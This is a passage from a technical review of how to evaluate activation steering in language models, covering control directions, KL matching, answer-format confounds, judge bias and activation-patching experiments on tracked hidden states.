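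One reason is that current models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 rescale the activation to a standard size before each main computation, so those computations depend on its direction, as Vu and Nguyen (2025) explain in *Angular Steering*. If the activation is (3, 0), adding (3, 0) doubles its length, but the next computation gets the same input as before. Adding (0, 3), which is just as long, turns the activation by 45 degrees. Vu and Nguyen also found that activations grow longer from layer to layer, so an added vector of fixed length is relatively large in an early layer and small in a late one.

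Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured the effect of changing an activation's length separately from the effect of turning it. They steered seven models toward truthfulness, positive sentiment or non-toxic text by setting the cosine between the activation and the concept's direction to a chosen value. They then multiplied the activation's length by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 without turning it further. The choice of length changed the average score on the target behaviour by at most 2.5 percentage points at a cosine of 0.7, and by at most 1.2 at lower cosines. It had a much larger effect on *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. At a cosine of 0.7, perplexity was 262 times its unsteered value at the shortest length and 84 times at the longest. The target scores at this cosine were still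 a few points above the unsteered scores, so steering can improve the intended measure even when the model has largely lost its ability to predict English text.

Length on its own also carried almost no information about these concepts. Probes given only an activation's length were right 45 to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and removing the length from full activations changed a probe's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation leaves more room for information other than the steered concept, but they didn't test this. Another possible explanation is that later layers add their output to the running sum, and the same addition changes the direction of a longer activation less.

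In a smaller check, they held both the length and the cosine fixed and turned the rest of the activation by about 11 degrees. Turning it toward random directions raised perplexity by 15 to 21%, compared with 32 to 43% for equal turns toward principal components of the activations. There were only two runs of each kind, but if the result holds, random directions are among the least disruptive comparisons available at a given size.

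### Matching the disturbance to neutral text

Luo and colleagues match comparison directions by their effect on the model's output. Their measure is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. They run the model on neutral prompts that have nothing to do with the behaviour, with and without steering, and average the divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities:

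κ = average over x of KL(p(· | x) ‖ p_steered(· | x))

Here x is a neutral prompt and κ is the disturbance to the model's output over the next 16 tokens. For each direction, they searched for a strength c that put κ between 0.09 and 0.11. They chose each strength without looking at the behaviour score, so they couldn't tune one direction to do better than another.

For small pushes, two approximations connect this disturbance to a behaviour score s:

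κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

Δs ≈ √(2κ) · (v · ∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

The Fisher information matrix F measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to small changes in the activation, and vᵀFv is their sensitivity to a push along v. The gradient of the score is ∇s. The second formula comes from solving the first for c and substituting the result into Δs ≈ c(v · ∇s). Once κ is fixed, the effect depends on how much the direction changes the score relative to how much it changes the output probabilities overall.

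Suppose that direction a has sensitivity 4 and raises the score by 1 per unit of length, while direction b has sensitivity 0.04 and raises it by 0.5. At length 1, a raises the score twice as much as b but disturbs neutral text 100 times as much. With κ set to 0.1 for both, a gets a length of 0.22 and raises the score by 0.22, while b gets a length of 2.24 and raises it by 1.12. Matching by length and matching by KL divergence can therefore rank the same two vectors in opposite orders.

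KL matching equalises the disturbance only on the chosen neutral prompts, so one direction may still disrupt the behavioural questions more than another. Each result also holds only for the value of κ used, since a vector's effect can change with its strength, as in Hewitt's experiments.

### Three families of comparison direction

Luo and colleagues applied KL matching to a CAA vector against sycophancy at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. On 128 questions, they measured how much steering changed the logit difference between the non-sycophantic answer and the sycophantic one. The vector v raised it by 4.23 on average, which multiplies the odds of the non-sycophantic answer by about 69. They then steered with 960 comparison directions, 320 from each of three families.

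The random directions have no connection to the model. The principal-component directions are random mixtures of the eight axes along which activations vary most, so they resemble the model's ordinary activity. To make the sign-shuffled directions, Luo and colleagues took the same pair differences used to build v, reversed each with 50% probability, and averaged the results. Shuffling keeps the texts, layer and construction method the same, and is meant to remove the consistent link with sycophancy.

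| Family | Effect at the 95th percentile | Directions that beat v | Adjusted p-value | Standard deviation of cosine with v | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Principal-component | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-shuffled | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

Luo and colleagues had set a threshold of 0.01 in advance, so v passed against the random and principal-component families but narrowly failed against the shuffled one. It would have passed with two shuffled vectors above it, and at the more common threshold of 0.05 it would have passed all three comparisons.

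The number of comparison directions limits how strong such a result can be. If k of B directions do at least as well as v, the uncorrected p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). The lowest possible value, when v outperforms every direction, is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 with 20 directions and 0.5 with one. Luo and colleagues began with 100 directions per family and found that no result could have met their threshold after correcting for three comparisons.

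The random directions raised the score by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of v's effect. Under the formula for small pushes, this average should be close to zero, because reversing a direction reverses its effect and a random direction is as likely as its reverse. So part of the change comes from disturbing the model in any direction. Perhaps a disruptive push weakens the model's initial preference, which on these questions leaned toward the sycophantic answer.

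### Why shuffled vectors resemble the original

The four shuffled vectors that beat v had cosines with it of 0.93, 0.87, 0.86 and 0.80, so they were close to being copies of v. This happens often enough to change what the comparison means, and the three pairs from the first section show why. Their differences were (2, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1) and (3, 1, 0), with mean (2, 1, 0). Reversing only the second difference gives a sum of (4, 1, 2), whose cosine with the mean is 0.88. Reversing only the first gives 0.75, and reversing only the third gives 0.45. The eight possible shuffles are the original, these three, and the same four with every sign reversed, so every shuffle has a cosine with the mean of at least 0.45 in absolute value, whereas a vector at a right angle to the mean would have a cosine of 0.

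Luo and colleagues derived a general formula. Let dᵢ be the difference for pair i, u the direction of the mean difference scaled to length 1, and εᵢ the random sign, +1 or −1. The part of the shuffled vector that lies along u is

(1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ (dᵢ · u)

Its average over all the coin flips is zero. Since the signs are independent, its variance is the sum of the squares (dᵢ · u)² divided by n², so its typical size is the root mean square of dᵢ · u divided by √n. The same reasoning gives the typical length of the whole shuffled vector as the root mean square of the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ divided by √n. A cosine is the part along u divided by the whole length, so √n cancels. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore approximately

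A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where rms stands for root mean square. A is close to 1 if the individual differences lie mostly along the mean direction, and close to 0 if they mostly point elsewhere. For the Qwen3-14B vector, A was 0.61, against a measured standard deviation of 0.58. Collecting more pairs doesn't bring it down, because n has dropped out.

If every pair had the same difference, A would be 1, and every shuffled vector would point in the same direction as v or the opposite one. Shuffling would make the vector much shorter, since most of the differences would cancel, but matching by length or KL divergence scales it back up. Nearly half of the shuffled vectors would then tie with v, and v would fail the test. So a failure against shuffled directions can be a sign that the pairs agree with each other, which is what a researcher wants.

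The same thing happened at other layers. Luo and colleagues simulated shuffling for three sets of pairs from two related Qwen models, at seven layers each. In the 21 cases, between 15 and 48% of the shuffled vectors had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the original. They point out that this doesn't invalidate the p-value, which is valid if either sign would be equally likely for each pair when the labels mean nothing. But the test has little power to separate v from unrelated directions if many of the shuffled vectors are nearly v, so they recommend publishing A and the cosines alongside the result.

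*How Far Can You Steer?* (November 2026) gives a more favourable picture of shuffled comparisons. It compares CAA with length-matched, label-shuffled and KL-matched directions at 109 combinations of settings. CAA improved the target behaviour by 0.124 on average, while the averages for the three other kinds were close to zero. This is good evidence that the typical comparison direction has much less effect than CAA. But about half of all sign-shuffled vectors point away from v, so their average would be low even if the best of them worked as well as v. The paper presents its comparison with the most effective directions as descriptive, because it tested only 20 of each kind.

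### How much the effect depends on pointing along v

After seeing the results, Luo and colleagues went back to the 960 directions and grouped them by their cosine with v:

| Average cosine with v | Number of directions | Effect, as a share of v's |
|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | 31 | −80% |
| −0.49 | 60 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 374 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 53 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 82 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 63 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 55 | 91% |
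| 0.90 | 26 | 97% |

The effect depends on direction. It changes sign for directions that point away from v, and adding −v lowered the score by 3.90, so v does more than disturb the model. Near v, however, the curve is almost flat. Directions with a cosine of 0.3 are more than 70 degrees from v and still produce nearly three quarters of its effect. The table doesn't prove that the angle alone produces the pattern, because the groups mix the three families, which also differ in other ways. The result comes from one behaviour in one layer of one model, and Luo and colleagues say the most important open question is whether it generalises.

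Another of their experiments bears on whether v is unique. They estimated the gradient of the behaviour score and built artificial vectors that combine it with an unrelated direction. Vectors with a cosine of 0.20 with the gradient raised the score by 4.27, slightly more than v did, although v's own cosine with the gradient was only 0.154. If the unrelated part is random, these vectors have an expected cosine with v of about 0.20 × 0.154, or 0.03. So vectors almost at right angles to v can match its average effect with the same harm to neutral text. Unlike the alternatives in Venkatesh and Kurapath's proof, these vectors needn't give the same outputs as v. But a researcher who reported only the average score couldn't tell them apart.

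### The tail test and the positive controls

Steering can backfire on some questions even when its average effect is good, so Luo and colleagues added a second requirement. They ranked the effects on the 128 questions, took the seventh-smallest, and required this value also to be better for v than for the comparison directions. For v it was −1.50, so steering moved the model toward the sycophantic answer by at least 1.50 on at least seven questions. The vector failed against all three families, with adjusted p-values from 0.79 to 0.97. At 0.97, about 310 of the 320 directions in one family did at least as well as v. A vector had to pass every part of the test against every family, so v failed overall.

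Luo and colleagues didn't measure how often the tail test would detect a specific vector, so a failure could mean that the test is too weak. They describe the result as a failure to establish specificity, not as evidence that the effect is unspecific. The tail result matters a good deal to someone who wants to deploy the vector, but less for the usual specificity claim, which concerns the average effect.

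A negative result would mean even less if no vector could pass, so Luo and colleagues later ran *positive controls*, cases where they expected success. One vector turned English text into French and another made text less toxic, each in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. This time they used 512 test items and 999 directions per family. The French vectors passed every part of the test in both models. The detoxifying vector passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. None of the three passes held up in a sensitivity analysis that allowed for a slight bias in the random signs.

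The controls also shuffled the signs differently. In each block of 16 pairs, exactly eight differences kept their sign and eight switched. Any component the 16 differences share equally then cancels completely, while independent coin flips usually leave some of it. Balanced shuffles should therefore resemble the original vector less and be easier to beat. The French vectors passed the balanced version, including the tail test, but it remains uncertain whether a good sycophancy vector could have passed the harder version with independent coin flips.

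### What each comparison supports

Comparing v with random directions of equal length can show only that v changes the behaviour more than a typical direction of that length does. It may do so because it disturbs the model more, as in the Gemma stories. Matching the directions by KL divergence removes much of that doubt by testing whether v changes the behaviour more for the same disturbance to neutral text. If v also has a larger effect than principal-component directions, it is unlikely to work merely because it lies where activations vary most. The results for the Qwen3-14B vector support all of these claims for the average effect.

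If a steering vector outperformed shuffled directions, that would support the further claim that the consistent labelling of the pairs matters. It would not show which consistent difference between the answers produces the effect. In the pairs that Luo and colleagues used, the non-sycophantic answer always began with "No" and the sycophantic one with "Yes". Randomly swapping the labels within a pair reverses both differences together, so shuffling cannot separate disagreement with false claims from a preference for the word "No".

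Testing whether a steering vector represents the concept it is named for requires a comparison in which that concept and the alternatives predict different results. Luo and colleagues asked about each of 64 facts twice, once with a user who was wrong and once with a user who was right. They steered two models and scored the answers in two ways. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, the vectors raised the correct answer's score when the user was wrong. In three of the four, the vectors also lowered that score when the user was right, which looks more like opposing the user than correcting errors.

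Comparing a steering vector with structured vectors can be a harder test than comparing it with random ones. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares vectors built to make a model carry out a particular task with other vectors of equal length. In a Llama model, the target vector had an effect of 0.82, and no comparison vector had an effect above 0.09. In a Qwen model, the target vector had an effect of 0.54 and a random vector 0.18, but three structured vectors had larger effects than the target, between 0.61 and 0.67.

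## Changing the answer format, the prompt and the measure

Suppose a researcher builds a steering vector from questions in which C always stands for "expected" and A for "taboo". If adding the vector makes the model answer C more often, it may have moved the model toward the idea of expected behaviour, or only toward the letter C. More questions in the same format can't separate these explanations, because both predict more Cs. Comparing the vector with random directions can't separate them either, because a vector that only promoted the letter C would also produce many more Cs than random directions do.

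Reassigning the letters does separate them. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) developed a test of this kind, Cross-Encoding Steering Evaluation, in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* They build a vector, fix its layer and strength, and apply it unchanged to the same held-out questions with the answers relabelled.

### Following the concept or the old letter

Gao and colleagues mainly used NormBank, a dataset of everyday behaviours that are taboo, normal or expected depending on the situation. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer. They paired such situations, always using the answer A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. From the activations just before the model answered, they built three CAA vectors (taboo to normal, taboo to expected, normal to expected) for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

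Now let A stand for expected, B for taboo and C for normal. If the taboo-to-expected vector follows the concept, it should raise A relative to B. If it follows the old letters, it should raise C relative to A. The two measures are

toward the concept: Δ[log p(A) − log p(B)]

toward the old letter: Δ[log p(C) − log p(A)]

where Δ is the change that steering produces. These are the averages over all three vectors and four models, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length:

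| What A, B and C stand for | Toward the old letter | Toward the concept |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

In the original format the two measures are identical, and the vector looks very effective. Under the reassignment in the example, steering moved the models by 3.00 toward the old letter, which multiplies that letter's odds against the other old letter by about 20. It also moved them slightly away from the concept, by 0.33.

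Despite the score of −0.33, part of the vector's effect probably did follow the concept, though the letters had a larger influence. A vector that acted only on letters, raising C by 1.5, lowering A by 1.5 and leaving B alone, would score +3.00 toward the old letter and −1.50 toward the concept, and the other two contrasts give the same figures. The measured value is well above −1.50.

### Letters, lines and other symbols

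In these tests C was always on the third line, so a push toward C could also be a push toward the last option. To separate the two, Gao and colleagues combined the six assignments of labels with six orders of the lines and three sets of symbols (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3), giving 108 conditions. They treated C, Z and 3 as the same symbol because each comes third in its set.

| Model | Toward the concept | Toward the old symbol | Toward the old line |
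|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

The old symbol mattered more than the old line in every model, and more than the concept in every model but Qwen. Its effect depended heavily on which symbols were used. In Mistral, the effect was 4.68 with A/B/C, 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with numbers. Gao and colleagues therefore don't conclude that the models represent an abstract "third symbol".

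A model that lost track of the new answer key might also seem to follow the old letters. Such confusion was plausible, because the unsteered models were right only about half the time on a task with three options. The team excluded the 10 of 72 combinations of model, assignment and symbol set in which the model failed a simple quiz on the key, and also repeated the analysis on questions that a model answered correctly under all six letter assignments. The old symbol still led the concept by 0.43 on average, so confusion about the key doesn't explain the result.

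### Depth and the part of the vector that does the work

The main tests used layers about three quarters of the way through each model. Gao and colleagues repeated the letter test at four depths with vectors of equal length, this time measuring changes in probability. The push toward the old letter was 0.065 at 50% depth, 0.130 at 62.5%, 0.215 at 75% and 0.160 at 87.5%. The concept was ahead by 0.061 at 50% depth, but the old letter was ahead by 0.236 at 75%.

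This limits how far the finding applies to ordinary CAA, since researchers usually steer at earlier layers. Panickssery and colleagues used layer 13 of 32 in the smaller Llama 2. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, the best layers were 35 to 52% of the way through three of the models, and 63 to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5. A late layer is close to where the model produces a letter, so it is a likely place to find a vector that acts on letters.

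To find what produced the effect, Gao and colleagues computed how each letter's logit responds to small changes in the activation. Between 4 and 16 dimensions, depending on the model, accounted for at least 90% of this sensitivity. They then split each steering vector into the part that lies in these dimensions and the part perpendicular to them. The part within these dimensions made up 15.4% of the vector's squared length, but on its own it kept 96.3% of the push toward the old letter. The perpendicular part kept 1.0%.

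Some of this follows from the method, since they chose the dimensions for their influence on the letters. But the result shows that no strong concept effect was hidden behind the letter effect. The perpendicular part moved the answers toward the concept by only 0.006, compared with 0.018 for the whole vector. The result is also a practical case of the ambiguity that Venkatesh and Kurapath describe, because replacing most of the vector would change these answers little.

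Taking the vector from an earlier point in the text didn't help. When the team recorded activations at the end of the situation, before the question and the options, the vector hardly steered at all. Its push toward the old letter fell from 0.218 to 0.004, and its push toward the concept fell from 0.017 to 0.007.

### Cases where steering followed the concept

Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions that are bad, ok or good, gave the opposite result. Averaged over the four models, steering shifted answers toward the concept under all five new assignments, and always more than toward the old letter. The difference between the datasets may come from the steering setup rather than from models representing good and bad actions more robustly than social expectations. For Llama, Mistral and Gemma, Gao and colleagues used middle layers on Social Chemistry 101, and at middle layers steering favored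 the concept on NormBank too. The steering strength and the way of pairing examples also differed.

The evidence from MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, is cleaner because the layers and strength were the same as for NormBank. Three models followed the old letters under every new assignment, while Qwen always followed the concept. Qwen was also the most accurate model under most assignments, which might suggest that models follow the letters when they are uncertain of the answer. However, Gemma answered correctly about 65% of the time and still followed the letters, which counts against this explanation.

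The most useful exception is a vector that the team made by averaging six vectors, one for each letter assignment, so that no letter consistently stood for any label. In the 108 conditions, this balanced vector favoured the concept in every model except Mistral, where it slightly favoured the old symbol. In the original format, its gain was 1.26, compared with 4.62 for the unbalanced vector. When the models had to write the label itself, the balanced vector had the larger gain, 3.91 compared with 2.85. Most of the original vector's apparent success therefore depended on the fixed letter assignment.

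Even on the test with written labels, a vector can score well because it encodes the word "expected", without affecting how the model judges behaviour. Gao and colleagues made another vector from prompts that contained only a label, with no situation to judge. It raised the written label by 2.62 and had little effect in the other formats.

### Steerability bias

Panickssery and colleagues' design for CAA already balances the letters A and B. A vector that only pushed the model toward A would help on about half of a balanced set of questions and hurt on the other half, so it couldn't produce a large average effect. Gao and colleagues tested the published hallucination and refusal vectors with A and B swapped, and the effects were 0.94 to 1.10 times as large as before. The simple letter confound is therefore a poor explanation for the hallucination and refusal results.

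Even with balanced letters, a vector works better on some questions than on others. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested CAA on 40 datasets, most of them about personas, in a Llama and a Qwen model. For each question, they steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, measured the logit difference between the two answers, and fitted a line, whose slope they call *steerability*. The slope varied widely between questions about the same trait. In several datasets it was negative for almost half of the questions, meaning that steering moved the model away from the trait on those questions.

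Part of this variation came from the format. Tan and colleagues randomised whether the target answer was A or B and, where relevant, Yes or No, but steering still worked better when the target had a particular letter or word. They call this pattern *steerability bias*. The vector for accepting changes to the model's goals worked better when the target was B, and the vector for the model knowing that it is a language model worked better when the target was A. Steerability bias differs from a model's general preference for one letter, which affects its answers even without steering.

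Balancing the examples doesn't control how later layers respond to the vector combined with a particular question. If those layers respond more strongly when the target is B, the vector will have unequal effects even though it contains no push toward B. This would count against a simple reading of the representation claim, in which the same push strengthens the same concept wherever it occurs.

The later work on relabelled answers confirmed in newer models that steering results can depend on the answer format. It didn't repeat the persona tests, and its strongest effects come from unbalanced vectors, so it supports this general finding more than the specific pattern of biases.

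### Changing the prompt

Tan and colleagues also changed the instructions around the questions. They told the model, in the system message or the user's message, that it did or didn't have a trait, such as believing that no humans are watching. Traits that were easy to steer with neutral instructions were usually easy to steer with the new ones (the rank correlation was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen). But the effects were weaker on average, and vectors tended to transfer less well when the unsteered model behaved differently under the two prompts. That is a problem for control, because people mainly want to steer a model toward things it doesn't already do.

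Changing the topic tests more directly whether a vector captures a general trait. *How Far Can You Steer?* built sycophancy vectors from questions about either politics or language research and tested each vector on the other topic. The vectors moved the answers in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases. Those that had worked reliably on their own topic typically had a little under half as much effect on the other. This suggests that the vectors partly generalise, but that much of their effect depends on the topic of the examples used to build them.

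### Forced choice and open-ended text

A vector can still work after all these changes and yet affect only the choice between two options. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) gave the first clear warning of this in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*. They steered Llama 2 toward corrigibility, a willingness to let people change it, and asked it to authorise a more formal tone. It chose the answer that authorised the change when given two options, but without the options it replied that it couldn't change its tone "without proper authorization".

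Reading only the generated text can also hide an effect of steering. Pres and colleagues steered the model toward short-term rewards and had it complete a sentence about whether to take a car now or wait for a better one. The model produced "latter", the option to wait. But "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, so sampling again could easily have given the opposite answer. Without steering, "immediate" wasn't among the ten most likely words.

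Pres and colleagues therefore measured how steering changed the likelihood of 50 pairs of answers to open-ended questions. The vector for short-term rewards made both kinds of answer less likely, and the sycophancy vector had almost no effect. However, GPT-4 wrote the answers, which they acknowledge may differ from what Llama 2 would write.

Gao and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they scored 918 answers that the models wrote themselves. They applied the published CAA vectors to both sizes of Llama 2, and three language models graded the answers from 0 to 10 for the target behaviour. The multiple-choice column below shows changes in the log-probability difference between the two options, and the last column shows changes in the median grade.

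| Behaviour | Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 7B | +2.82 | +0.29 |
| Hallucination | 13B | +3.81 | +2.72 |
| Refusal | 7B | +2.80 | −0.36 |
| Refusal | 13B | +3.76 | +0.10 |
| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 | +1.74 |
| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 | +0.49 |

Only the signs are comparable between the columns, since the scales and steering strengths differ. In open-ended text, the only increases clearly above zero were for hallucination in the larger model and sycophancy in the smaller one. Multiple choice can overstate control, as the refusal vector strongly shifted the models towards the refusing option but didn't make them refuse more in open-ended text. It can also understate control. Someone who used only the multiple-choice test would have discarded the sycophancy vector, which made the smaller model's open-ended answers more sycophantic.

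*How Far Can You Steer?* found similar results for these two behaviours in four models. On a scale from 0 to 4, sycophancy rose from 1.35 with the vector subtracted to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with the vector added. Adding the refusal vector didn't increase refusals. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether the vector was added or subtracted, so the vector seems to have disturbed the models more than it controlled hallucination.

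Some of these failures may come from building vectors out of answer letters. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues built vectors from whole written responses in *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), averaging the activations over all the tokens. Steering at the best layer raised Gemma 2's sycophancy score from 0.35 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. A Qwen model's survival instinct score rose only from 0.39 to 0.45, and they didn't test refusal. Their training responses came from a model told to show the trait or its opposite, so the vectors may partly capture obedience to that instruction.

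Hundia and colleagues also tested the model's representations more directly. They ran the unsteered model on text generated with steering and checked whether its activation lay on the side of the vector that matched the behaviour. In multiple choice, the match was nearly perfect for short-term rewards, corrigibility and hallucination, but close to chance for sycophancy and survival instinct. In open-ended text, it varied widely between traits and models. A direction that reliably separates answer letters may therefore be a poor indicator of the same trait in ordinary writing.

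### Damaged text and biased judges

Open-ended text is closer to what people care about but harder to score. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered the summaries of 13 models toward a topic, sentiment, reading level or toxicity. Moderate steering strengths worked for everything except toxicity. Above a strength of about 2, the models began to invent facts that suited the target, and then repeat words associated with it. A sentiment classifier may still give a high score to text that just repeats cheerful words.

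Hallucination is especially hard to score because nonsense can be mistaken for it. Hundia and colleagues therefore counted a combination of layer and strength only if more than 28 of 32 responses were at least moderately fluent. A fluency filter like this catches obvious breakdown but not every loss. *How Far Can You Steer?* selected strengths that kept losses on three standard benchmarks within 3 percentage points. At those strengths, accuracy on a set of maths problems still fell by about 10 points on average, although most of the individual declines were within the margin of error.

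Most of these studies use a language model as the judge, and such judges can reward style. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one formatted with markdown and the other in plain prose. The models chose markdown more often than plain prose, by 10 to 76 percentage points. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models chose it 73 to 97% of the time. Some models also favoured longer answers. A steering vector that made answers longer or added lists could therefore earn a better score without changing the intended trait. Judges in steering studies usually score one answer instead of choosing between two, so the size of the bias may differ.

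Researchers can avoid the judge by returning to answer letters, as *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) does in a supplementary test with randomly assigned letters, but this brings back the limits of forced choice. Gao and colleagues instead checked their judges against people. Two annotators scored 180 of the answers without knowing the model, the steering strength or the automatic score, and an author, also blinded, settled 17 large disagreements. The judges' scores correlated at 0.93 with the final human scores. The two sets of scores also agreed on whether steering had raised or lowered the behaviour in 10 of 12 combinations of model, behaviour and strength. This second comparison matters more, because a judge can rank answers well overall and still mismeasure the effect of steering. *How Far Can You Steer?* has no human check of this kind, so its open-ended results are less secure.

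## Experiments in which the internal state is known

A steering vector that still works after every change of format and scoring could work in two ways. It may change a value that the model computes from, so that later layers proceed as if the prompt had been different, or it may make the chosen answer more likely without changing the value that normally produces it. Only the first supports the use claim. The answer alone can't distinguish them, but the model's next steps sometimes can. When a later step updates the value, the update should start from the changed value in the first case and from the original in the second. To run this test, a researcher has to know what the internal value is and how it should change.

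### Activation patching

*Activation patching*, or an *interchange intervention*, replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves an activation, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces the activation in the same place with the saved one. If the model now outputs "Paris", the part of the model that produced this activation probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

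A patch can also replace only the part of an activation that lies along one direction v of length 1:

h′ = h + (v · h_source − v · h) v

Here h_source is the saved activation. This has the same form as steering, but the strength comes from the difference between two ordinary runs instead of the experimenter's choice, so the value along v is one that the model produced. But the rest of h comes from the other run, and the model may never produce the two parts together.

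### A hidden bit with known rules

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve built a task in which a model must track a state through a series of moves. One version uses the quaternion group, whose eight elements are 1, i, j, k and their negatives. Each move multiplies the current state on the left by i, j, −i or −j, with ij = k and ji = −k. Starting from 1, the moves j and then i lead to k, while i and then j lead to −k. The order of the moves changes only the sign, so the model can't work out the sign just by counting moves. The sign is the hidden bit, and the letter is the visible part of the state. The second version uses the dihedral group of order eight, which has the same visible part but a different rule for the hidden bit.

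Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write out the state after every move, using arbitrary letters for the symbols. They then gave it the correct states up to some point and edited the layer-12 activation at the token for the current sign. The edit added the difference between the average activations for the two signs, restricted to a 16-dimensional part of the activation space, and left the token in the text unchanged. If the text shows k and the next move is i, the correct next state is −j. If the model instead computes from the edited value, −k, it should write j.

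The model's next sign matched the edited state in 80% of cases under the quaternion rules and 91% under the dihedral rules. After edits of the same rank in random dimensions, or in the dimensions outside the chosen 16, it matched the edited state in about 2% of cases. This rate is far below the 50% expected from guessing because the model almost always continued correctly from the original state.

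An edit that only pushed the model toward a plus sign could also produce j in this example. The *move-swap* test checks for this by keeping the edited state and changing the next move. From −k, the move i leads to j, but the move j leads to −i, so the sign of the answer should change with the move. The model's answer matched the correct result for the move it was given more often than the result for the alternative move, by 57 percentage points under the quaternion rules and 68 under the dihedral ones.

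The *conflicting-continuation* test checks whether a saved activation carries the next answer from its own run, which it could already contain because the prompt lists all the moves in advance. Shih and colleagues inserted activations from runs in which the state was the edited one but the next sign was wrong for the current move. The model's answer fit the current move in 80% of the quaternion cases and 90% of the dihedral ones, and matched the saved run's answer in the rest. They also repeated the main experiment in Mistral-7B, where agreement with the edited state was 93% and 94%.

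Neither test rules out the possibility that the edit simply reverses whatever sign the model was about to write. That would give the same results, because under both sets of rules reversing the current sign always reverses the next one. This explanation is less likely because, under the quaternion rules, blocking a single attention link, from the current sign to the position where the model predicts the next one, removed 94% of the effect. Blocking a matching link from the letter removed almost none. With the first link blocked and no edit, however, the model still gave the correct next sign 82% of the time, so it must have another source for the answer, perhaps the list of moves. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the model can compute from the value at this token, but weaker evidence that it normally has to.

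Shih and colleagues also varied the number of dimensions in the edit. One dimension was enough under the quaternion rules, but under the dihedral rules the edit worked only when they added the second direction to the leading one. Methods that take the first principal component as the steering vector may therefore fail, because the direction with the most variation need not be the one that later layers use.

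This positive case needed fine-tuning. The unmodified Qwen model stayed at chance, which is unsurprising because the prompt didn't explain the rules. A more useful comparison is a model trained on the same moves and final answers but without the intermediate states, which also stayed at chance. Under the dihedral rules, a probe could read the next sign from this model's activations with 76% accuracy, but editing the current sign didn't redirect the model.

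The test requires only inference, because the edits leave the weights unchanged. A researcher could run it on any trained model with a state that changes according to a known rule. Fine-tuning was a way to get such a state. Sycophancy has no comparable rule for predicting what a model should do next if its level of sycophancy is 2 instead of 1.

### Function Vectors and natural-sized edits

Todd and colleagues introduced *Function Vectors* in 2024 to make a model carry out a task, such as translation, without valid examples in the prompt. Shih and colleagues built theirs from prompts with ten worked examples and a new word to translate or convert. They also made a second version of each prompt with the answers shuffled among the examples, so that "dog" might go with "gato". They then ran the model on shuffled prompts, inserted each attention head's average output from the correct prompts,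 and picked the heads that did most to restore the right answer. The Function Vector is the average output of these heads over 45 correct prompts.

The first test of the method used the fine-tuned quaternion model, with vectors built from its written states. Steering produced the intended next sign in 64% of new cases, compared with 80% for the direct edit. From the outputs alone, someone might have taken the two edits for the same intervention. Yet their median cosine similarity was only 0.25, and at most 13% of the Function Vector's squared length lay in the 16 dimensions that held the sign. Later layers could still convert one edit into the other, and comparing the edits themselves wouldn't detect this.

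For ordinary tasks, they tested whether steering recreates the activation the model has when it performs the task naturally. If it does, copying that activation from a correct prompt into a shuffled one should move the model toward the correct answer. So should adding the Function Vector after scaling it down to the size of the difference between the two runs' activations. They tried this with one task in each of two models, using 64 new prompts per task. The table shows how far each change moved the model toward the correct answer, as a share of the effect of patching the final token's activation at every remaining layer.

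| Change to the run on the shuffled prompt | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation at every remaining layer | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Natural activation at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function Vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function Vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural difference, enlarged to the Function Vector's length | 0.612 | −0.101 |

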